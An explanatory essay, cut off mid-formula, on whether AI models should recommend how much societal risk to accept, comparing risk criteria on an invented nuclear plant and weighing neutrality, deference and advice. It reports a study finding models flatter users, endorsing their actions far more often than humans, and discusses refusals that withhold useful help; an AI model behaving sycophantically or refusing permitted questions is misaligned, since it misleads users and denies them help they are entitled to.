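# Should AI systems recommend how much risk society should accept?

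## What it means to ask how much risk society should accept

Engineers, economists and regulators have argued since the 1960s about how safe a useful but dangerous technology must be before a society should allow it. Their subject is societal risk, the chance that an activity harms many people at once, as distinct from the danger to any one person. People now ask AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same question. One user lives near the site of a planned nuclear plant and asks whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic accident is low enough. Another sits on a university committee reviewing a proposal to make a flu virus spread more easily, to learn which natural strains to fear, and asks what chance of a laboratory escape would be too high. A third works for a legislator and asks how likely a disaster would have to be before the government should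 stop a company from deploying a new AI system.

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person or a society will accept for a given benefit. All three are asking what that tolerance should be.

### The parts of the question

An answer depends on how likely a harm is and how large it would be, both of which specialists estimate. They have more evidence for a nuclear reactor, where they can study decades of operation and model how pumps and valves fail, than for an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody has deployed yet. Multiplying the yearly probability of an event by the number of deaths it would cause gives the expected deaths per year, which is the average over a very long run of years.

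How much risk to accept also depends on the benefit, and the benefit depends on what would happen otherwise. Turning down a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Turning down the flu research may mean a country takes longer to make a vaccine.

It also matters who bears the risk and who benefits. People living near the plant bear most of the danger, while everybody gets the electricity. Individual risk, the yearly chance that an activity kills or harms a given person, can therefore be tiny on average but still fairly high for a family living next to the plant. An escaped virus would reach people in countries that had no part in the research and perhaps little to gain from it.

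A single disaster can do more harm than many small accidents with the same total death toll. Suppose two industries each kill ten people a year on average. One does so in ten separate accidents every year. The other kills 100,000 people in a single day about once every 10,000 years, and nobody in between. Someone who considers only expected deaths has no reason to prefer either industry. Many people would prefer the first, and they can defend that preference. Losing 100,000 people in one place would also destroy the hospitals, schools and local government that the survivors depend on, while ten scattered accidents would not. Others reply that each death is as bad as any other, so giving disasters extra weight will sometimes mean spending money where it saves fewer people.

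Finally, somebody has to decide, and the people who bear the risk may or may not have consented to it.

### Reading the level from behaviour, or asking people

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that analysts could find the acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people already tolerate. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the dangers and benefits of each activity. If so, analysts can use accident statistics and economic data to infer the trade-off people are willing to make, then apply it to something new. For electricity, Starr counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear plants.

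The method is reliable only if people who live with a risk consider it a fair bargain. They may instead never have heard of the risk, or be unable to afford to move away from it. The method also needs a record of the death rate society has come to tolerate, and no such record exists for engineered viruses.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) tested Starr's assumption directly by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. For each one, the participants estimated the present risk, the benefit, and the level of risk they would find acceptable. They mostly judged present risks to be too high, which is evidence against inferring what people accept from how they currently behave. They saw little relation between an activity's present risk and its benefit, but they would accept more risk where they saw more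 benefit. The participants therefore believed in the kind of trade-off Starr described, but did not believe that society had already achieved it.

Surveys also have problems. Seventy-six members of one organisation do not represent a whole society, and respondents can call a risk too high without having to pay to lower it. People also react to features that a death count leaves out, such as whether they chose the exposure, whether they dread the outcome and whether the benefits go to someone else. An analyst who wants a single number has to decide which of these reactions to take into account. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology and political science of the time and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold.

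### Putting a price on risk

Regulators who use cost-benefit analysis try to avoid setting a risk threshold by estimating how much a reduction in risk is worth. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $50 for a measure that lowers their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average the measure would prevent one death among them. Economists call that $5 million the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price at which someone would agree to die. A regulator can then require every safety measure that costs less than $5 million per death averted and reject those that cost more. The acceptable risk is whatever remains once the required measures are in place.

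The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed a test of this kind in October 1980. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death. It also proposed a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 to give early deaths more weight when many occur in one accident than when they occur one at a time. The coefficient is an exponent, so 100 early deaths in one accident count as 100^1.2, or about 250 "equivalent" deaths, while 100 accidents with one early death each count as 100.

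The committee had to set these figures by judgment rather than calculation. It decided that a cancer death years later should count a fifth as much as an early death, and that 1.2 was a better exponent than 1 or 2. It called the criteria "decision rules" and described them as a first step for discussion.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), raised a different objection in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A test that only balances costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit can justify any danger to the people exposed. HSE added that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits. Distribution is a further difficulty because people with less money can pay less for safety, so the value that economists derive from willingness to pay is lower in poorer populations.

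### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is based on the idea that everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, however much others would gain by withholding it. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a new nuclear reactor, recommended that HSE explain to the public what level of risk it tolerated. HSE then set out its approach for the first time in 1988, for nuclear power. The 2001 document extended the approach to other industries, and HSE still lists that document in its *Expert guidance on risk management*.

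The framework has three bands, and for risks of death HSE gives them numbers:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, save in exceptional cases | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | between the two limits | between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

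In the middle band, an operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. The limit on public risk is a hundred times higher than one in a million, the level below which HSE would not usually ask for more safety measures. HSE defends that level by comparing it with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. By "tolerable", HSE means that society as a whole will live with a risk for the sake of the benefits, even if not every member agrees.

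Those bands cover the risk to an individual. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from a cluster of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. Like Starr, HSE inferred a limit from risk that had already been accepted, but it relied on a single case. HSE warns that the criterion may not hold for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

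Limits also have practical weaknesses. To show that nobody exceeds one, analysts often have to assume the worst case, which overstates the risk and raises the cost of controlling it. Limits for individuals usually make no difference. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, a risk in the "broadly acceptable" band, but HSE still stepped up enforcement because some of the victims were tenants whose landlords had skipped a cheap safety check. HSE describes its numbers as guidelines for its own decisions, but industry widely uses them as targets. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise this practice from the standpoint of consultants who do such assessments, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

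The British numbers are under review. In July 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, published a draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The draft keeps HSE's bands but has a stricter threshold for disasters than the one from Canvey Island. The total chance of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Other thresholds would be looser. Inspectors currently stop asking for improvements when the yearly radiation dose to a member of the public is below 0.02 millisieverts, and ONR (2026) proposed, in the accompanying consultation document, to raise that threshold to 0.1 millisieverts.

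More changes may follow. In March 2026 the government told the UK Parliament that it would convene an expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the framework for nuclear power. The panel's deadline was June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. At the end of September, a think tank found that the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late, as Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. ONR planned to publish its final principles by the end of the year and to update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings.

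The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals set two numerical objectives relative to risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These limits are about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year, respectively. Both objectives concern the average person near the plant, and neither caps the number of people a single accident may kill.

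The policy statement was never a regulation, but it influenced many of the NRC's decisions, as Travers (2001) noted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a staff paper that recommended amending it. The NRC's 2025 history still treats the 1986 text as the final version. The rules for exposure below the limits are less settled. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reported that the NRC planned to drop the separate requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Without a duty to keep reducing exposure, more depends on where the limit is set.

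### One plant under several criteria

Suppose a nuclear plant in a country of 50 million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 of them. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The expected toll is 100,000 divided by 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. Across 50 million people, the average individual risk is 1 in 5 million a year. That is a fifth of the upper limit of HSE's broadly acceptable band, 1 in a million a year, so the plant's risk is broadly acceptable by this measure.

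But the neighbours face a higher risk than the average. Someone who lives so close that the accident would certainly kill them faces the full 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's limit for a member of the public.

Starr's yardstick gives a different result. If the plant has a capacity of a million kilowatts, 10 expected deaths a year is two and a half times the number Starr counted for a conventional station. But the committee that advised the NRC in 1980 used an estimate of 10 to 200 deaths from air pollution for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity from coal, roughly a year's output for a station of that size. By that estimate, the nuclear plant would cause no more deaths than the coal plant, and possibly far fewer.

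Under the committee's cost-benefit test, 10 expected deaths, valued at $5 million each, would justify spending up to $50 million a year to remove the danger if the deaths are early ones. Applying the coefficient of 1.2 as an exponent makes 100,000 deaths in one accident count as a million, which raises that limit to $500 million a year. Whether the plant should run then depends on what safety measures cost.

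Now take the limits on disasters. The ONR draft allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 100 or more deaths, and the plant exceeds that tenfold. HSE's criterion is harder to apply. Read literally, it allows an accident with "50 people or more" dead up to once in 5,000 years, and a plant that has one every 10,000 years would satisfy it. But it would be odd to permit 100,000 deaths as often as 50. One way to extend the criterion is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, N:

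$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{N}$$

At N = 100,000 the permitted frequency is 1 in 10 million a year, and the plant exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. This extension is illustrative, because HSE has set no limit for accidents of that size. Someone who thinks the badness of a disaster grows faster than its death toll would lower the permitted frequency more steeply as N rises.

The same plant easily meets the criterion for average individual risk but fails the one for risk of disaster by a factor of ten or a thousand, so whether its risk is acceptable depends on which criterion is used.

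### Three policies for a model's reply

An AI model asked about this plant can follow a policy of deference, applying a criterion for acceptable risk that it takes from the user, the public or an authorised body. For a British plant, it might use ONR's disaster limit and report that the plant fails. For a user who cares only about the average risk per person, it would report that the plant passes.

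Neutrality means setting out the considerations and positions without endorsing a level of risk. A neutral reply could work through the same arithmetic and explain why people disagree about disasters. In the extreme form of neutrality, the model declines to discuss the question.

A substantive answer recommends a risk level or range and gives reasons for it. The model might recommend that no plant should have more than a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing 100,000 people, because a country can recover from scattered accidents but may not recover from the loss of a city. A conditional recommendation is more cautious. The model works out which risk level follows from which stated values and leaves the choice of values to the user. For example, someone who counts every death equally, however it happens, could accept this plant if it replaces a dirtier coal station, but someone who wants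 a firm cap on disasters could not.

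## The case for staying neutral or declining

People who want AI models to stay neutral about the nuclear plant usually think it is worth asking whether the plant's risk is low enough, but they object to a model settling the question.

One argument for staying neutral or declining is that reasonable people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The plant in the example passed one criterion and failed another by a factor of a thousand, though nobody had made a mistake. Someone who dreads the loss of a whole city and someone who counts every death alike may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the risk. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give such disagreement as a reason to want neutrality, although they deny that anyone can fully achieve it. It is hard to know which viewpoint is best, and a neutral reply respects the people who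 hold each one.

Disagreement alone does not rule out giving advice, since engineers and newspaper columnists recommend things that reasonable people reject. But columnists lean in different directions and readers can compare them, while a single AI model talks to millions of people and may lean the same way in every conversation. Fisher and colleagues cite several experiments in which talking to a biased model changed people's political opinions. A slight lean towards caution, repeated to everyone who asks about nuclear power, could matter more than any one columnist's campaign.

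Defenders of neutrality also want users to reach their own conclusions. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) called forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". The companies that train these models are also unelected. A developer that taught its model to favour a risk limit of 1 in 10 million would be lobbying on every proposed reactor without having to defend that number at a public inquiry.

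### Refusing, explaining and arguing on request

A model can stay neutral by refusing the topic, by explaining it without a verdict, or by arguing whichever side the user asks for.

The best argument for refusing to answer is that even a careful explanation can steer people, because somebody has to choose which facts to include and which to put first. A refusal involves no such choices, and Fisher and colleagues note that users can easily recognize one. But it also gives users no information to help them decide.

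An explanation gives them a good deal. Suppose the person who lives near the planned plant asks whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people is low enough. A neutral reply might read:

> On these figures, the plant would cause an average of 10 deaths a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 5 million for each of 50 million people. An American estimate from 1980 put the deaths from a large coal station's air pollution at 10 to 200 a year, so if the alternative is coal, the plant may save lives. You live close by, so your own risk could be as high as 1 in 10,000 a year, which Britain's workplace safety regulator treats as the most a member of the public should normally bear. A draft British nuclear standard would allow accidents that kill 100 or more people only once in 100,000 years, and this plant would exceed that limit tenfold. Both limits are judgements, and you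 can reasonably think them too strict or too lax. People who count every death equally tend to look at the average and at what the plant would replace. People who want a cap on disasters argue that losing a city does harm beyond the number of deaths. Others ask whether the neighbours agreed to the risk and what they get in return. Which of these matters most to you? I can make the strongest case for either side.

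This reply makes no recommendation, but the order of its facts still matters. It opens with an average that makes the plant look safe. The same facts would leave a different impression if it opened with 100,000 deaths.

The offer in the last sentence is the third way of staying neutral, which is to argue whichever side the user requests. A resident preparing for a public hearing could ask for the case against the plant, and an employee of the operator could ask for the case in favour. Each would get a one-sided text, but the model stays neutral by being willing to work equally hard for both. OpenAI's 2025 examples include an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys and a reply to a user who writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind. The company ruled out targeted manipulation of political views. A model could write a speech about the plant for a general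 audience, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on one neighbour's insecurities.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six behaviours that the company wants from its model, Claude, in political conversations on its own platforms. Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions and lean towards balanced information. It should be accurate and comprehensive on any topic. If a user asks, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, well enough that people on each side would recognise and support the description of their views. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and use neutral terms rather than loaded ones where possible. It should treat a range of views with respect, generally without unsolicited judgement or persuasion.

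Anthropic puts these behaviours into the system prompt, the instructions Claude sees before a conversation starts. It also trains Claude by rewarding replies that fit certain character traits, which it writes in the first person. Under one trait, Claude is generally happy to give opinions, but on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration it discusses perspectives without taking sides: "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Under another, Claude answers so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A third rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

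Businesses that build products on Claude do not have to follow these standards. A reactor company or an anti-nuclear campaign could configure Claude to reflect its own view, within Anthropic's usage policy.

OpenAI's policy has been moving away from refusal since at least February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) set out the principle that models may discuss any idea unless doing so would cause significant harm. Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual matters. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context "without taking a stance", except that it should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

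Neutrality under these rules is a default that users can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone to hints in the conversation but should give up objectivity only on an explicit instruction. A user who sounds frightened of radiation might get a gentler reply, but the model should not quietly adopt an anti-nuclear position. A user who wants that position can ask for it, and then they know the answer isn't neutral.

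The same document explains why OpenAI does not train its models to act on their own idea of the public good. If models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI believes greater intelligence would not solve this, because intelligence alone cannot settle which trade-offs to make between values. The argument is about obeying instructions and applies less strongly to advice, because a user can ignore a recommended risk level but has less recourse when a model refuses a request.

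OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as built around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they want. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the new standard.

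*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage that comes close to the subject of societal risk, according to which a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what a person really wants or "what future society should choose". The word "privately" leaves some room for a model to recommend a risk level openly, give its reasons and leave the decision to others. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

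### Do rules for partisan topics cover risk?

Neither company's examples mention an acceptable chance of disaster. Anthropic's post is about politics, its test focused mainly on current political discourse in the United States, and the trait about withholding opinions lists subjects American parties have long fought over. Nuclear power is a political issue in many countries, so a question about one plant probably falls under the policy. It is less clear whether the policy covers the university committee's question about the flu virus, because few voters have a view on it and it does not divide neatly between left and right. But specialists can disagree about it for moral as well as scientific reasons, so Anthropic's advice to represent several perspectives where consensus is lacking still applies.

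OpenAI's 2025 categories are easier to apply, though they split the question in two. How likely the plant is to fail is a factual matter, and the model should follow the best evidence. Whether society should accept that likelihood has the same form as the question about euthanasia, so the model should not take a stance. OpenAI's closest worked example asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The reply OpenAI approves gives arguments for and against, then describes tax rates as a matter of balancing revenue, economic impact and values. It doesn't recommend a rate, so by analogy a model would not recommend a level of risk. This assumes that facts about risk can be separated from values, which some philosophers dispute.

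OpenAI also told its models in 2025 to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, so a neutral model may still reject extreme levels of risk. Suppose the plant's yearly chance of killing 100,000 people were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000. The average person's risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the British limit for a member of the public, and the plant would fail even the test it had passed most easily. A model can call that unacceptable without taking sides in any serious dispute. It would withhold judgment only within the range that people actually argue about, and someone has to judge where that range ends.

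### Neutrality as equal approval

Telling a model to be balanced does not specify what a balanced answer looks like. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test that researchers could run. Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, first rejects two simpler ideas. One is to train a model never to change anyone's mind, which would require it to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody. The other is to ask for objectivity, but a writer can mislead people using only true statements. For example, "The average risk is 1 in 5 million" and "an accident would kill 100,000 people" can both be true of the same plant, but either one alone gives a distorted picture.

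Stray's alternative adapts Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others. They do not ask whether it is the answer those people would have liked. The best answer is the one that every side approves at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. If $p_g(a)$ is the share of group $g$ that approves answer $a$, the model should solve

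$$\max_a \; p(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_1(a) = p_2(a) = \dots = p_n(a) = p(a)$$

In an invented example, researchers test three replies about the plant. The first dwells on coal and the low average risk, and 80 per cent of the plant's supporters approve of it but only 25 per cent of its opponents do. The second covers both the average and the disaster limits, and 60 per cent of each side approve. The third is a refusal, which 10 per cent of each side approve of. The rule selects the second reply. The refusal treats both sides equally but still does badly because it includes nobody's view.

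Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, an answer can be persuasive as long as people on all sides consider the presentation fair. It can even give a verdict, although a verdict on a bitter dispute would probably lose one side's approval. On such questions the highest achievable approval rate may be low, perhaps 20 per cent, because partisans tend to see bias in even the most careful reporting. Stray illustrated the idea with three model answers about the war in Gaza and judged which would do best, without surveying anyone.

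The hardest part is deciding who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and expects a test could handle only three to five groups. The test would count small groups as much as large ones, which would help the people who live next to the plant. Most of the people the flu research puts at risk have never heard of the proposal, and many live in other countries, so a survey of people who already have an opinion would miss nearly all of them.

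Approval is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Stray expects people in a dispute who care about evidence to withhold approval from sloppy answers. But opponents who believe that the plant has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster might also reject a correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. To win their approval, a model would have to give a vaguer estimate.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues doubt that any test could certify a model as fully neutral. The ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. The middle of a spectrum is also a position. If one camp would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and another demands 1 in 100 million, a model that picks 1 in a million as a compromise has made a recommendation. Training makes neutrality harder, because people with their own biases write the texts that models learn from and rate the replies used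 to train them. And since models generate text partly at random, one that is balanced on average can still give one user a lopsided answer.

"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should try to approximate neutrality, which the philosopher Joseph Raz described as a matter of degree. The paper proposes eight techniques. Some apply to single replies, some to a whole system, and one to the market in which many systems compete.

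| Where it applies | Technique | What it would mean for the plant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Reply | Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the current legal limit | The fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reply | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long replies, and weak views can look strong |
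| Reply | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the bias | The label does not remove the influence |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same treatment, wherever they live | It ignores what the particular user needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It can entrench what people already think |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
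| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and people must know each model's leaning |

Several of these approaches would not ordinarily count as neutral. A model that takes a side and discloses its bias still gives a substantive answer, and one that mirrors the user comes close to deferring to them. Only the first three keep the model from endorsing a level of risk.

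Stray thinks that a market of biased models is not enough, because it would direct people towards systems that already agree with them, and because no designer can work out in advance the right stance on every dispute in every country. Stray cites Emillie de Keulenaar's finding that models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A widely used model needs some default for the many questions its makers never considered, which probably include how much risk from a particular laboratory is acceptable.

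### Objections and replies

Critics of neutrality argue that silence favours existing policy. Fisher and colleagues accept this point because they think inaction helps whichever side is already stronger. OpenAI made a similar argument against refusal in 2025, writing that declining to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Which side silence helps depends on who has to act. A plant that needs a licence may not get built if the public hears no argument for it, but silence helps a company that can release an AI system without permission.

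Defenders of neutrality can reply that a recommendation would not cleanly cancel this tilt toward the status quo, because it would add a push chosen by the developer, which might be larger and in the wrong direction. A model can counter the tilt without recommending anything by pointing out that the current limit is one option among several and that rejecting a proposed plant has risks too. This reply supports a model that explains the question, but not one that refuses to answer, and it gives very little support to one that only recites the present rule. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A model that replies "the current allocation is 30 per cent" has avoided the question, yet it may seem to have endorsed the figure.

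Balance can also mislead when the evidence is lopsided, because giving equal space to a strong case and a weak one makes the weak one look respectable. OpenAI's 2025 answer was to give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Under that rule, a model's answer can be neutral about how much risk to accept and still include the plain fact that coal smoke kills people. But the rule is hard to apply when acceptance and evidence conflict, as they would if most of the public overestimated the chance of a meltdown. Stray would sometimes include a poorly supported belief, for example when the user holds it or a public decision depends on it, in the hope that it will fail on its merits. That seems right for a risk question, provided the reply also makes clear which estimate the evidence supports.

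The third complaint is that neutrality withholds useful help, which is hard to answer when a model stays neutral by refusing. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing can do harm, for instance by keeping a minority from learning its rights. A model that refuses only some requests can also be biased overall, for example if it argues for nuclear plants but declines to argue against them. In their illustrative scheme for choosing a technique, they prefer partial information or avoidance to outright refusal when a balanced overview is not feasible. Refusal is easier to justify when the information itself is dangerous. A model should not help people imitate the flu researchers by making a virus more contagious, but it can still discuss what chance of escape a committee should tolerate.

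An AI system that explains the options without giving a verdict withholds much less than one that declines to answer, but it may leave out what the user needs most. The member of the university committee has to vote, and a fair summary of four schools of thought includes no advice on how. A conditional recommendation would partly fill this gap by showing which vote follows from which values. Defenders of neutrality would leave the choice between those values to the committee member, whom the university appointed to make this judgement and can hold responsible for it.

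## The case for deferring to users, the public or authorised bodies

A deferential model gives the committee member a level of risk chosen by the user, the public or an authorised body. Users are entitled to make up their own minds, the public bears the risk, and regulators have a legal duty to set limits and must defend them. The three may disagree about the same plant, so a policy of letting humans decide doesn't settle which of them should.

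### Adopting the user's tolerance

A financial adviser asks how large a loss a client could stand and then picks investments to fit. A model can treat societal risk the same way. Suppose the person living near the planned plant would accept it if it killed no more people than the coal station it replaces, provided that nobody faced more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying from it. The model might reply:

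> The plant meets your first condition because its average of 10 deaths a year is no higher than the lowest estimate for a comparable coal station. It fails your second because the people living closest would face a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000, ten times your limit. By your standards, the plant is unacceptable unless the operator can make the accident ten times less likely.

This answer does not depend on the developer's opinion, and the user can check every step. It also ends with advice the user can take to a public hearing.

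Most people have never put a number on the risk of disaster they would accept, so an AI system that defers to them has to ask. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026), 254 people described two risky decisions from their own lives, such as a change of career, and compared replies from a bold AI model and a cautious one. Their answers to survey questions about willingness to take risks predicted which replies they preferred, while their choices between money gambles did not. Asking people how cautious they are would therefore probably be more informative than offering them hypothetical bets. But the study covered personal risks, and someone willing to gamble their savings may still want strict limits on nuclear reactors.

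The plant also endangers people who never spoke to the model. A mountaineer may be comfortable with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, but that gives the neighbours no reason to accept it. Defenders can reply that the model is advising one citizen with one vote, and that elections and inquiries exist to combine many such opinions. This reply is more convincing for the neighbour than for the member of the university committee, who may hold one of a handful of votes on a danger to people in other countries.

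Adopting a user's values can also turn into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models 11,587 prompts, including requests for everyday advice and posts from a Reddit forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, and they endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts.

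Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again, which gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

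Personal quarrels are very different from reactor safety, but the researchers also noticed that people often took neutral replies as approval. A model that adopts a user's limit without comment may therefore seem to have endorsed it.

The best defence is to defer on how much risk is tolerable, but never on facts. A model can accept that a user wants nobody to face more than a 1 in 100,000 risk, and still correct them if they think coal smoke is harmless. It can also ask for the limit before doing the calculation, so the user can't pick one that gives the answer they want.

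### Reporting what the public accepts

Opinion polls show what the public accepts on some questions, but pollsters rarely ask about anything as specific as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing 100,000 people. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, propose filling the gap with simulated people, a method they call simulation-augmented generation. The model first picks a reference population that suits the question, such as the adults of the user's country, and the user may be able to change it. Next, it puts the question to AI simulations of individual members of that population, who answer in their own words. It then combines their judgements into one reply and shows whom it consulted and how representative the result is. With invented results, the reply about the plant might read:

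> I consulted simulations of ten people chosen to represent adults in your country. Six would accept the plant if it replaces a coal station. Three would accept it only if the chance of the accident fell to 1 in 100,000 a year. One opposes nuclear power altogether. No real person answered this question, and so few people live as close to the plant as you do that the ten may not include any of them. I can consult simulated residents of your district separately.

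Milli and colleagues argue that when a question has no correct answer, the main way a model can fail is by steering people to a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. They want the model to act as a mirror of society. Learning that six in ten people accept something still influences users, but if the model simulates public opinion accurately, that influence comes from fellow citizens rather than a company.

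A widely used classification, from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), separates this aim from two others. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents every reasonable answer, which is close to neutrality. A "steerable" model faithfully adopts a chosen perspective, as deference to a user or a regulator requires. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 per cent of the public would accept the plant, a strictly distributional model would tell six users in ten that it is acceptable and the other four that it isn't. That helps a researcher running a mock survey, but the neighbour would get one opinion drawn at random. Simulation-augmented generation instead includes the spread of opinion in every reply.

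Sorensen and colleagues see difficulties with all of these. Presenting every reasonable answer risks false balance, as neutrality does. Steering a model towards a group's perspective can reduce the group to a stereotype. Matching a population's distribution of opinions means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear which population a chatbot with users everywhere should match. They also report early evidence that the standard methods for training models to follow human preferences make the models match real distributions less closely.

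### How ten simulations could represent a country

Consulting millions of simulated people about every question would be slow and expensive. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) worked out how few simulated people would be enough. They drew on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a decision, and required proportional representation. If a model selects $k$ answers on behalf of $n$ people, a group of at least $\ell n/k$ people is entitled to $\ell$ of those answers. If the model selects ten answers, for example, 30 per cent of the population is entitled to three.

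How strong the claim is depends on how far the group agrees. Let $r_i(o)$ be how highly person $i$ rates answer $o$. For every such group $S$ and every answer $c$ that the model left out, at least $\ell$ of the selected answers $o$ must satisfy

$$\max_{i \in S} r_i(o) \ge \min_{i \in S} r_i(c)$$

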